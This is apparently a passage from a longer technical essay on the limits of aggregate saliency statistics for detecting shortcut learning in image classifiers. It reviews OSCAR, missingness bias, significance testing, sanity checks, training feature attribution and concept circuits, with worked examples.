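A stable statistic can still carry little information about what a model has learned. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a network on handwritten digits with random labels. The network performed no better than guessing, but for most saliency methods, its maps for an image of a zero looked very similar to those of a network trained on the correct labels. Some numerical measures distinguished maps that looked alike, so judging by eye was part of the problem.

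An average over thousands of such maps would be precise, but it would mostly show the shape of the digits. Comparing it with another model's average helps separate what the trained model does from what any model's map would show on these pictures.

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, build this comparison into a method called OSCAR. It tests whether a classifier uses cues related to a sensitive attribute, such as sex, and needs three models:

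- the test model, which is the one under investigation
- a balanced baseline, trained on the same task with data in which the attribute does not go with the label
- an attribute model, trained on the baseline's images to predict the attribute itself

If a classifier for blond hair has learned to use gender as a shortcut, the regions important to its predictions should resemble the gender model's regions more than the baseline's regions do.

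### From maps to correlations

The method turns the saliency maps of a shared test set into one list of numbers per model:

1. Make a saliency map of every test image for each of the three models. The main experiments use Grad-CAM, but occlusion maps would also work.
2. Divide the maps into regions, using a regular grid, superpixels (areas that follow edges in the average test image) or an anatomical atlas.
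3. Average the saliency within each region and rank the regions of each image, with rank 1 for the most important.
4. Take the median rank of each region over all the images. The list of medians is the model's rank profile.

With 1,000 test images, occlusion maps for three models would take 510,000 runs of the classifier.

OSCAR then compares the profiles. Write $r_{TA}$ for the correlation between the test and attribute models, $r_{TB}$ for that between the test model and the baseline, and $r_{AB}$ for that between the attribute model and the baseline. The pairwise correlation $r_{TA}$ is hard to interpret alone, because all three models may favour the centre of the picture. The partial correlation removes whatever a straight-line relationship with the baseline can explain from both profiles, then correlates the remainders. The deviation correlation removes it only from the test model's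 profile:

$$\rho_{\text{partial}} = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}}, \qquad \rho_{\text{dev}} = \frac{r_{TA} - r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{1-r_{TB}^2}}$$

Two invented cases show the difference the baseline makes:

| Case | $r_{TA}$ | $r_{TB}$ | $r_{AB}$ | Partial | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models favour the centre | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
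| The baseline uses other regions | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The test and attribute models are equally similar in both rows, but the second row is the only one where they share something the baseline lacks.

To locate the similarity, OSCAR standardises the two remainders and multiplies them region by region. These products, divided by the number of regions minus one, add up to the partial correlation, so a map of them shows each region's contribution. Achara and colleagues treat regions with high positive values as shortcut regions. But the product of two negative numbers is also positive, so hair, for example, could have a high value because the test model and the gender model both give it less weight than the baseline would predict. Checking the signs of the remainders would show whether both models give a region more weight than predicted or less.

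Using the median rank across images limits which shortcuts OSCAR can find. If a watermark matters in 20% of the images, the median rank of its region mostly depends on the other 80%. OSCAR is therefore better suited to attributes that every image has, such as a person's sex, than to occasional marks. The researchers acknowledge that a shortcut may affect only a subset of the images.

### What the significance tests cover

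OSCAR uses a permutation test to check whether the match between regions could be a coincidence. The test shuffles the regions of the rank profiles 10,000 times and counts how often a random arrangement gives a correlation as strong as the real one. To account for variation between images, OSCAR also bootstraps the test images 10,000 times to get a 95% confidence interval.

The permutation test is probably too lenient, because neighbouring regions tend to have similar values, and two unrelated maps that are smooth in this way can correlate strongly by chance far more often than two shuffled ones. *Spatial null models*, a guide to such tests for brain maps, calls this kind of reshuffling naive because it destroys the data's spatial structure.

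Even tests designed to preserve a map's spatial structure can produce too many false positives. In *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025) studied a test that rotates a brain map on a sphere instead of shuffling it. When they simulated unrelated maps on the brain's folded surface, the false positive rate rose above the intended 5% as the maps became smoother. In their simulations, discarding the 77.5% of rotations that most distorted distances brought the rate back to about 5%.

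Grad-CAM maps are especially smooth. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the last convolutional layer of ResNet50, one of the networks in the OSCAR experiments, outputs a 7 by 7 grid. The values for all 256 superpixels are interpolated from those 49 grid values, so they aren't 256 independent observations. A partial correlation of 0.9 would very likely pass a stricter test, but a weak one might not.

### Faces, X-rays and brain scans

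Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on planted shortcuts in three datasets. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise blond hair. The test model's training set had 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men with other hair colours, but only 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. The researchers planted a similar link between sex and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, and between sex and Alzheimer's disease in the ADNI brain scans.

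They also used the contribution maps to correct the models. Just before each network pools its features over the image, they gave less weight to regions aligned with the attribute model and more to those aligned with the baseline. They chose the strength of this correction on three quarters of the test images and measured its effect on the rest. As a control, they repeated the correction with ten shuffled maps. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy for whichever combination of label and attribute the model handles worst:

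| Data and network | Partial correlation | Worst-group accuracy, original | With contribution map | With shuffled maps (mean ± SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ResNet50 | 0.96–0.97 | 20.8% | 74.8% | 21.1% ± 19.8 |
| CelebA, InceptionV3 | 0.85–0.86 | 17.2% | 38.0% | 27.1% ± 10.9 |
| CheXpert, ResNet50 | 0.90–0.92 | 25.9% | 30.3% | 21.2% ± 15.0 |
| CheXpert, InceptionV3 | 0.76–0.80 | 34.6% | 33.4% | 26.1% ± 11.5 |
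| ADNI, 3D ResNet50 | 0.89 | – | – | – |

The ranges cover different grids and superpixels, so how the image was divided made little difference. The researchers did not try the correction on brain scans, which would have required fitting the map back to each person's anatomy.

For ResNet50 on CelebA, the correction reduced worst-group error from 79.2% to 25.2%. This is better evidence that the regions matter than the correlation is, because it comes from changing the model and measuring the result. The other results are less convincing. InceptionV3's result on CelebA is only one standard deviation above the average for shuffled maps, so some random corrections probably did about as well. On CheXpert, the correction helped one network slightly and made the other slightly worse.

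The high correlations come from an easy test, because hair colour and gender went together in 99.5% of the test model's CelebA training images. A network trained on them was close to being a gender classifier. A more informative experiment increased the two rare groups in steps until they made up 40% of the training data. The partial correlation fell as the shortcut weakened, to below zero for CelebA and towards zero for CheXpert. Achara and colleagues suggest the difference arises because gender cues are localised in faces but spread out in X-rays. This is plausible, but two datasets are not enough to establish it.

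The same experiment shows that OSCAR does not measure what information a model's features contain. A simple classifier could recover gender from ResNet50's internal features almost equally well whether the model was trained on skewed or balanced CelebA data. Given a random man and a random woman, the classifier would have rated the man more likely to be male 98.2% of the time with skewed data and 97.2% with balanced data. The balanced model had much higher worst-group accuracy, even though its features still contained this information.

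To check stability, the researchers trained 100 versions of each model with different seeds. The pairwise and partial correlations were highly stable for ResNet50 and InceptionV3, and the deviation correlation was slightly less so. Individual maps can therefore vary while the median over 1,000 images hardly changes. However, the main comparison used CelebA, and the other experiments used one seed per model. Stability also depended on the saliency method. VGG16 gave more stable results with layer-wise relevance propagation, and MobileNetV3 with Grad-CAM.

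### How much the baseline can carry

Similar rank profiles are correlational evidence, as Achara and colleagues acknowledge. Two models can use the same region for different reasons. In a chest X-ray, one might respond to fluid and another to the shadow of breast tissue in the same place. The baseline should account for this because it is also meant to detect fluid, but only if its profile accurately reflects the evidence for the task.

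Suppose the test model uses only legitimate evidence, and its profile has a correlation of 0.8 with the attribute model's because the two kinds of evidence overlap. With a perfect baseline, the partial correlation would show no similarity beyond the task. But suppose the baseline's profile is a noisy version of the same evidence, and its correlation is 0.8 with the test model's profile and 0.64 with the attribute model's. The partial correlation is then 0.62, although the test model does not use the attribute. Averaging the profiles of several baselines trained with different seeds would reduce this error.

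A good baseline can also be impossible to train. CelebA had only 1,374 blond men available for training, so even the "balanced" set had fewer of them than of the other groups, which had 2,500 images each. For ADNI, the researchers could not make the two training sets the same size while keeping one heavily skewed and the other balanced, so they had 1,289 scans from 303 people for the baseline and 1,347 scans from 320 people for the test model. The attribute model for ADNI was also only 79.3% accurate, so its profile is a less reliable guide to where the brain scans show a person's sex.

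OSCAR also requires researchers to know which attribute to suspect and to have labels for it. With those labels and a balanced test set, they can find out whether the model performs worse for some groups by comparing accuracy, without saliency maps. OSCAR adds an indication of where in the image the problem lies. Researchers could then cover those regions in new images and check whether more predictions change than when they cover regions of the same size elsewhere.

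## Errors that remain however many images are used

Averaging over more images reduces random error, but it does nothing about an error that affects every image in the same way. Suppose the drop in score that researchers measure for a region of image $i$ is

$$d_i = t + b + e_i$$

Here $t$ is the drop they would see if they could remove the region perfectly, $b$ is an error common to all the images, and $e_i$ is random error with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The mean over $n$ images typically misses $t$ by about

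$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows. Take a region that the model ignores, so $t = 0$, with $b = 0.05$ and $\sigma = 0.2$. The average measured drop is then 0.05:

| Images | Standard error | Typical 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.046 to 0.054 |

With 16 images, the interval still contains the correct value, zero, but with 10,000 it is very narrow around a wrong value. Bootstrapping the images cannot reveal this error, because it measures only how much the results vary between images.

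### Covered images can look like something else

A grey or black patch can cause an error shared across images, because a photograph with such a patch is unlike anything in a normal training set and the patch itself can suggest a class. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) calls this distortion missingness bias.

Researchers divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 196 patches and blacked out more and more of them. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, relabelled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. Scattered black squares look rather like a crossword. With half of the patches hidden at random, the network's predictions across the dataset shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton".

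The labels changed quickly even when the researchers hid the least salient patches first. Once they had covered a quarter of the picture, the new labels mostly had little to do with what was still visible. The bias may therefore explain some of the label flips for rock walls in Hinns and Martens' climbing photographs.

The dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel all gave similarly biased results. Blurring reduced the bias, but people could still roughly make out the subject of a fully blurred photograph. A blur can make a region look less important than it is because some of the evidence remains.

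Jain and colleagues also tested the effect on LIME, a saliency method that hides random combinations of regions and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. They generated LIME explanations with eight fill colours and compared the highest-ranked patches. For ResNet-50, explanations with different colours agreed hardly more than random rankings would.

The bias is milder in a standard occlusion map, where a 32×32-pixel patch covers only 2% of a 224×224-pixel image, than in LIME, which hides many regions at once. It matters more when researchers cover a large segment, or several regions together to look for redundant evidence.

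The shared error $b$ is unlikely to be the same for every region, because a black patch barely alters a night sky but adds sharp edges to a field of snow. If $b$ were the same everywhere, it would raise all the values equally and leave their order unchanged. But if snow is usually at the bottom of the photographs, the black patches could create a band there in the mean map.

### Removing the bias

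Deleting patches from a vision transformer's input, as in the token test described earlier, avoids the need for a fill value. When Jain and colleagues did this, a small transformer often kept its original label, and when the label changed, the new one was usually related to the old one. Blacking out patches disrupted this transformer's predictions less than ResNet-50's, and deleting them disrupted the transformer's predictions even less.

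They also removed people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the models still reported the same other objects. The transformer's answers were more stable than ResNet-50's. The test is sensible, but some of the changes may be justified, since a person can be evidence that the object beneath them is a skateboard.

A convolutional network needs a complete image, so it cannot skip patches. One alternative is remove and retrain (ROAR), which Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2018 and which trains new networks on images with missing pixels so that such images are no longer unusual. When Jain and colleagues hid half of the patches during training, ResNet-50 became much more stable. Removing the patches its LIME explanations ranked highest now changed more predictions than removing random ones.

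The retrained network is a different model, so a hospital that wants to know whether its current X-ray classifier uses metal tokens may get the wrong answer by testing a retrained copy. Training on images with parts hidden may even lead a network to learn several substitutes for each cue, although that experiment did not test this.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, leave the model unchanged and correct its output. They measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after masking. If $P_c$ is the share of intact images that the model assigns to class $c$, and $Q_c$ is the share of masked images, the bias is

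$$D = \sum_c Q_c \ln\frac{Q_c}{P_c}$$

Suppose a model labels half of a set of scans "tumour", but only 20% of them after masking. Then $D = 0.2 \ln 0.4 + 0.8 \ln 1.6 = 0.19$. $D$ is zero when the class frequencies stay the same, even if individual predictions change in both directions and cancel out.

The correction replaces the logits $z$ of a masked image with $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a matrix of weights and $b$ is a vector of constants. The researchers choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected prediction matches the model's prediction for the intact image. They recommend a separate correction for each fraction of the image that is hidden.

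On one of the three medical image collections, this reduced $D$ from 0.170 to 0.009, compared with 0.097 for a mean-colour fill and 0.150 for a modified architecture. Retraining did best on brain scans. These models were vision transformers, so using a transformer does not remove the bias if researchers black out patches instead of deleting them. In one example, a transformer changed its answer from "tumour" to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas, although the tumour was still visible.

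The method takes little compute and seems useful, but a low $D$ does not prove that the corrected drops measure what the model relies on. The correction is meant to restore the original prediction even when the mask hides the tumour, so it may also cancel part of a real effect. Sridhar and colleagues do report better LIME explanations on brain scans, judged by whether the highest-ranked features were enough to preserve the model's confidence.

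The correction may also do little to change the order of regions in an occlusion map. Every masked copy hides the same share of the image, so every copy gets the same correction. If that correction only adds a constant to the logit, all the values in the map change by the same amount and the order of the regions stays the same.

### Cues that one patch cannot remove

Redundant evidence causes an error in the other direction. In the $\max(a, b)$ model, covering one of two equally strong cues has no effect, so the mean drop is still zero after a million images that contain both. Suppose every horse photograph in a dataset has a watermark, and the horse alone is enough for the label in 95% of them. Covering the watermark then changes the prediction in at most 5% of the photographs. The flip rate measures how often the prediction depends on having the watermark, which may be much less often than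 the watermark alone would be enough.

Some cues have no particular location. A colour cast, for example, tints the whole image, and tissue slides from two laboratories can differ in this way. Delzer and Bender cite networks that appeared to detect cancer but relied on staining patterns specific to a scanner or laboratory.

Suppose a model's score depends only on the average redness of the image, and removing the tint everywhere would lower the score by 1. A 32-pixel patch covers one forty-ninth of a 224-pixel image, so removing the tint from one patch lowers the score by about 0.02. Every position gets this same value, so the mean map is flat however many images are averaged. A reader could easily conclude that the model uses no particular cue, when it relies entirely on colour.

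The fill value can completely hide the effect of an image's tint. If researchers fill each patch with the image's own average colour, the covered area keeps the tint, and the drops in the model's score average zero across the map. Recolouring the whole image would reveal the effect, but researchers would have to suspect that colour matters before running that test.

### Conditions missing from the dataset

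An aggregate saliency statistic describes a model on a particular collection of images. Suppose removing snow lowers the "wolf" score by 0.6 in every image that contains snow. If 2% of the images in a collection contain snow, the mean drop is 0.012. In a collection of winter images where 70% contain snow, it is 0.42. Drawing more images from the first collection only brings the estimate closer to 0.012.

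Relative aggregation solves this problem only if the collection includes some pictures with snow. Delzer and Bender point out that validation and test sets often contain the same shortcuts as the training data, so accuracy remains high until the model is tested on different images. If all the cancer slides come from one laboratory and all the healthy slides from another, no slide in the dataset shows cancer with the second laboratory's staining. Researchers would have to collect or create such slides to find out which cue the model uses.

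Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, give an example in which the cue is missing from the test pictures. They trained a network to tell sheep from cows, with a red square in the bottom right corner of the training pictures of sheep. Without the square, the network often labelled sheep in the test pictures as cows. A Grad-CAM map of one such mistake mainly highlighted the sheep. Averaging the maps of thousands of these test pictures would not reveal the square, because none of the pictures contains it.

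### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can measure such errors by testing saliency methods on models whose behaviour they already know. An influential early example was *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018). Bacha and George summarise it as showing that some methods can produce similar maps even after researchers randomise the model's parameters or, as in the digit experiment described earlier, shuffle the training labels.

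Occlusion is less exposed to this criticism because it measures the output of the model itself, but it is not immune. In a linear model with random weights, the typical size of a patch's value is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i \in \text{patch}} (x_i - f_i)^2}$$

where $x_i$ is a pixel's value and $f_i$ is the fill. Objects that stand out from the fill therefore tend to have large values, positive or negative, even though the model has learned nothing. A mean of absolute values could show a clear outline of these objects.

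Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help people find a shortcut they don't know about. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the shortcut to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the shortcut's class. They considered a model to rely on the shortcut if more than 85% of the images switched, and to be normal if fewer than 10% switched for every shortcut and class.

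They then tested four gradient-based saliency methods, but not occlusion. One measure compared each map of an image containing the tag with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The score is a standard measure of visual similarity, with 1 for identical pictures. The next table gives the results for plain gradients and for guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network:

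| Images | Gradient, model uses tag | Gradient, normal model | Guided backpropagation, model uses tag | Guided backpropagation, normal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps resembled the ideal map even for models that ignored the tag. For plain gradients on dogs, the normal model's maps were closer to the ideal map than the maps of the model that relied on the tag. Averaging the saliency on the tag over many images could therefore wrongly suggest that a model relies on the tag. None of the methods worked reliably for a blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

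Another measure compared the two models' maps of images without a tag. For three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak on the paper's own scale. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps did not reveal the shortcut. They may be right, since two normal models trained with different seeds could also have different maps, but the score is hard to interpret without that comparison.

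They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Among people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts, those without explanations gave the flawed model a median rating of 4, and those who saw one of three types of explanation gave it a 3. The explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Among people who had been warned, only those who saw results from TCAV, the concept-based method described earlier, gave a median rating below 3.

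### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps may contain more information than people notice. For each of three shortcuts planted in simple computer-generated images, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without it. They then trained a classifier to identify the kind of network from one saliency map, and tested it on maps from 60 networks not used in its training.

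One shortcut was random noise over the whole picture, a diffuse cue. The classifier identified the networks that relied on noise with 71.7% accuracy on one dataset and 98.7% on the other. On the second dataset, it was right 98.4% of the time even for images without noise from classes unrelated to the shortcut. People could see no obvious sign of the shortcut in these maps.

Cardozo and colleagues also criticised the similarity measure. In their test, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 against the ideal map. This makes the absolute scores from Adebayo and colleagues harder to trust, although the images and maps differed between the two studies.

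The reply changes the conclusion about saliency maps more than it changes how they are used in practice. The classifier was trained and tested on networks with the same shortcut, so somebody had to know the shortcut to train it. The experiment does not show that such a classifier would recognise a shortcut it had never encountered.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that some saliency methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The result assumes that the model could be any member of a fairly flexible class, a condition that neural networks easily meet. It also assumes that the method has completeness and is linear, meaning that the map of two models added together is the sum of their maps. Occlusion is linear but generally lacks completeness, so the theorems do not cover it directly.

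Suppose a model has one feature, and its score is 0 when the feature is 0 and 1 when the feature is 1. Replacing 1 with 0 lowers the score by 1, whether the score rises steadily between those points or peaks at 0.5 and then falls. The size of the drop therefore doesn't show how a small change to the feature would affect the score.

The theorems concern explanations of single inputs, so they do not rule out learning more from many images. If the feature has a different value in each image, the separate drops show more of the curve. Averaging the drops into one number would discard that information.

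### Checks with different errors

Comparing the model with a reference model can cancel some shared errors. If models A and B have the same error $b$, then

$$(t_A + b) - (t_B + b) = t_A - t_B$$

The comparison works only if the error is the same in both models. Jain and colleagues found much stronger missingness bias in ResNet-50 than in a transformer, so the reference should have the same architecture and similar training. The comparison also cannot recover a cue that produces no drop in either model.

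Editing the suspected cue directly is usually more convincing. Adding the cue to images that lack it can reveal a shortcut that removal misses, because the new image may contain no other evidence for the class. The test also works for diffuse cues, such as a tint or blur, which researchers can add to a whole picture. Adebayo and colleagues used this kind of test to establish which of their models relied on a shortcut, and Lapuschkin and colleagues used it when they added source tags to photographs and removed them. Aggregate saliency statistics can suggest which cues to edit.

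Combining several methods helps only if they have different weaknesses. A finding that holds for both a grey fill and deleted patches is more reliable than one that holds for grey and black fills. But grey fills and patch deletion both remove one region at a time, so they could still miss the same redundant cue.

### Tracing predictions to training images

Bacha and George's method, training feature attribution, looks for cues in the training data instead of the test image. It first measures how strongly a training image affects the prediction for a test image. Let $g_{\text{train}}$ and $g_{\text{test}}$ be the gradients of the model's loss on the two images with respect to its parameters. The influence score is the cosine of the angle between them:

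$$S = \frac{g_{\text{train}} \cdot g_{\text{test}}}{\|g_{\text{train}}\|\,\|g_{\text{test}}\|}$$

A small training step on the first image should improve the prediction for the second if $S$ is positive and worsen it if $S$ is negative. The method then calculates how $S$ changes with each pixel of the first image, which gives a saliency map of that image.

In the sheep experiment, the most influential training images for a misclassified sheep were sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square. The method could therefore reveal a cue missing from the test picture.

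To check the maps, Bacha and George used CIFAR-10 photographs held back from training. They paired 50 test images with 20 influential photographs each, for 1,000 pairs. For each pair, they kept only some pixels of the influential photograph, trained the network on it for one step and measured the change in loss on the test image. Keeping the 20% of pixels with the highest saliency lowered the loss by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. Keeping the whole photograph lowered the loss by 0.218, so the selected pixels accounted for only part of the benefit.

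They also planted a coloured patch in 0% to 100% of the training images of dogs and then added the patch to test images of ships. As the patch became more common in training, the network misclassified more of these ships as dogs, and a larger share of the highest saliency in the training images fell on the patch. They used five ships and ten training images per ship at each level, so each share is an aggregate over 50 maps.

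The method still explains one pair of images at a time, so a claim about the whole model requires combining many maps. It also requires access to the training data and the model's internals, which an outside auditor often won't have. A colour cast could spread the saliency over the whole training image, as it does in an occlusion map.

### Concept circuits inside the model

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) look for global structure in the connections of vision transformers. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the transformer's calculations. Only a few of its units may be active at once, which encourages each unit to represent a recognisable concept, such as "wheels" or "grid". People work out what a unit represents by looking at the images that activate it most.

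A concept circuit is a diagram of how these units influence one another across layers. The connection from unit $s$ to unit $t$ has a raw weight $w_{st}$, which comes from the transcoder's parameters. Some units have strong connections but are rarely active together, so the researchers multiply each weight by the share of the data in which both are active:

$$\hat{w}_{st} = P(s \text{ and } t \text{ both active}) \times w_{st}$$

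These adjusted weights depend on a dataset, although Chen and colleagues describe the global circuit as independent of the input. A raw weight of 2 between units that are active together in 1% of the data becomes 0.02, while a raw weight of 0.5 between units active together in 20% becomes 0.1. A strong but rare shortcut can therefore rank below a weak but common cue, as it can with absolute aggregation.

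To test the circuits, the researchers replaced the activations of the ten most strongly connected concepts with their averages in each of 50 ImageNet classes. The accuracy of the image-and-text model CLIP fell from 60% to 22%. When they chose the concepts by raw weight instead, it fell only to 48%. Replacing random concepts raised accuracy to 66%, which suggests the measurement is somewhat noisy, but the fall to 22% is much larger than this 6-point rise. The drops for two other transformers were smaller, from 76% to 62% and from 70% to 44%.

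The researchers also searched for shortcuts automatically, by looking for concepts that are strongly connected to a class but rarely appear with it. They found "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds, which agree with earlier research. But this rule would miss a shortcut that appears in almost every image of a class, because the method would label any concept that is both common and influential as "causal".

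Their final test used photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, in which the background is a known shortcut. After they suppressed concepts related to the background, CLIP's accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 48% to 71%, while its accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. Suppressing the same number of random active concepts instead reduced accuracy on the waterbirds to 22%, so the choice of concepts mattered. The researchers found the concepts by comparing images with water and land backgrounds, so this part of the method required knowing the shortcut. They also acknowledge that the transcoders capture the transformer's attention only indirectly, and that the global circuits do not fully represent cause and effect.
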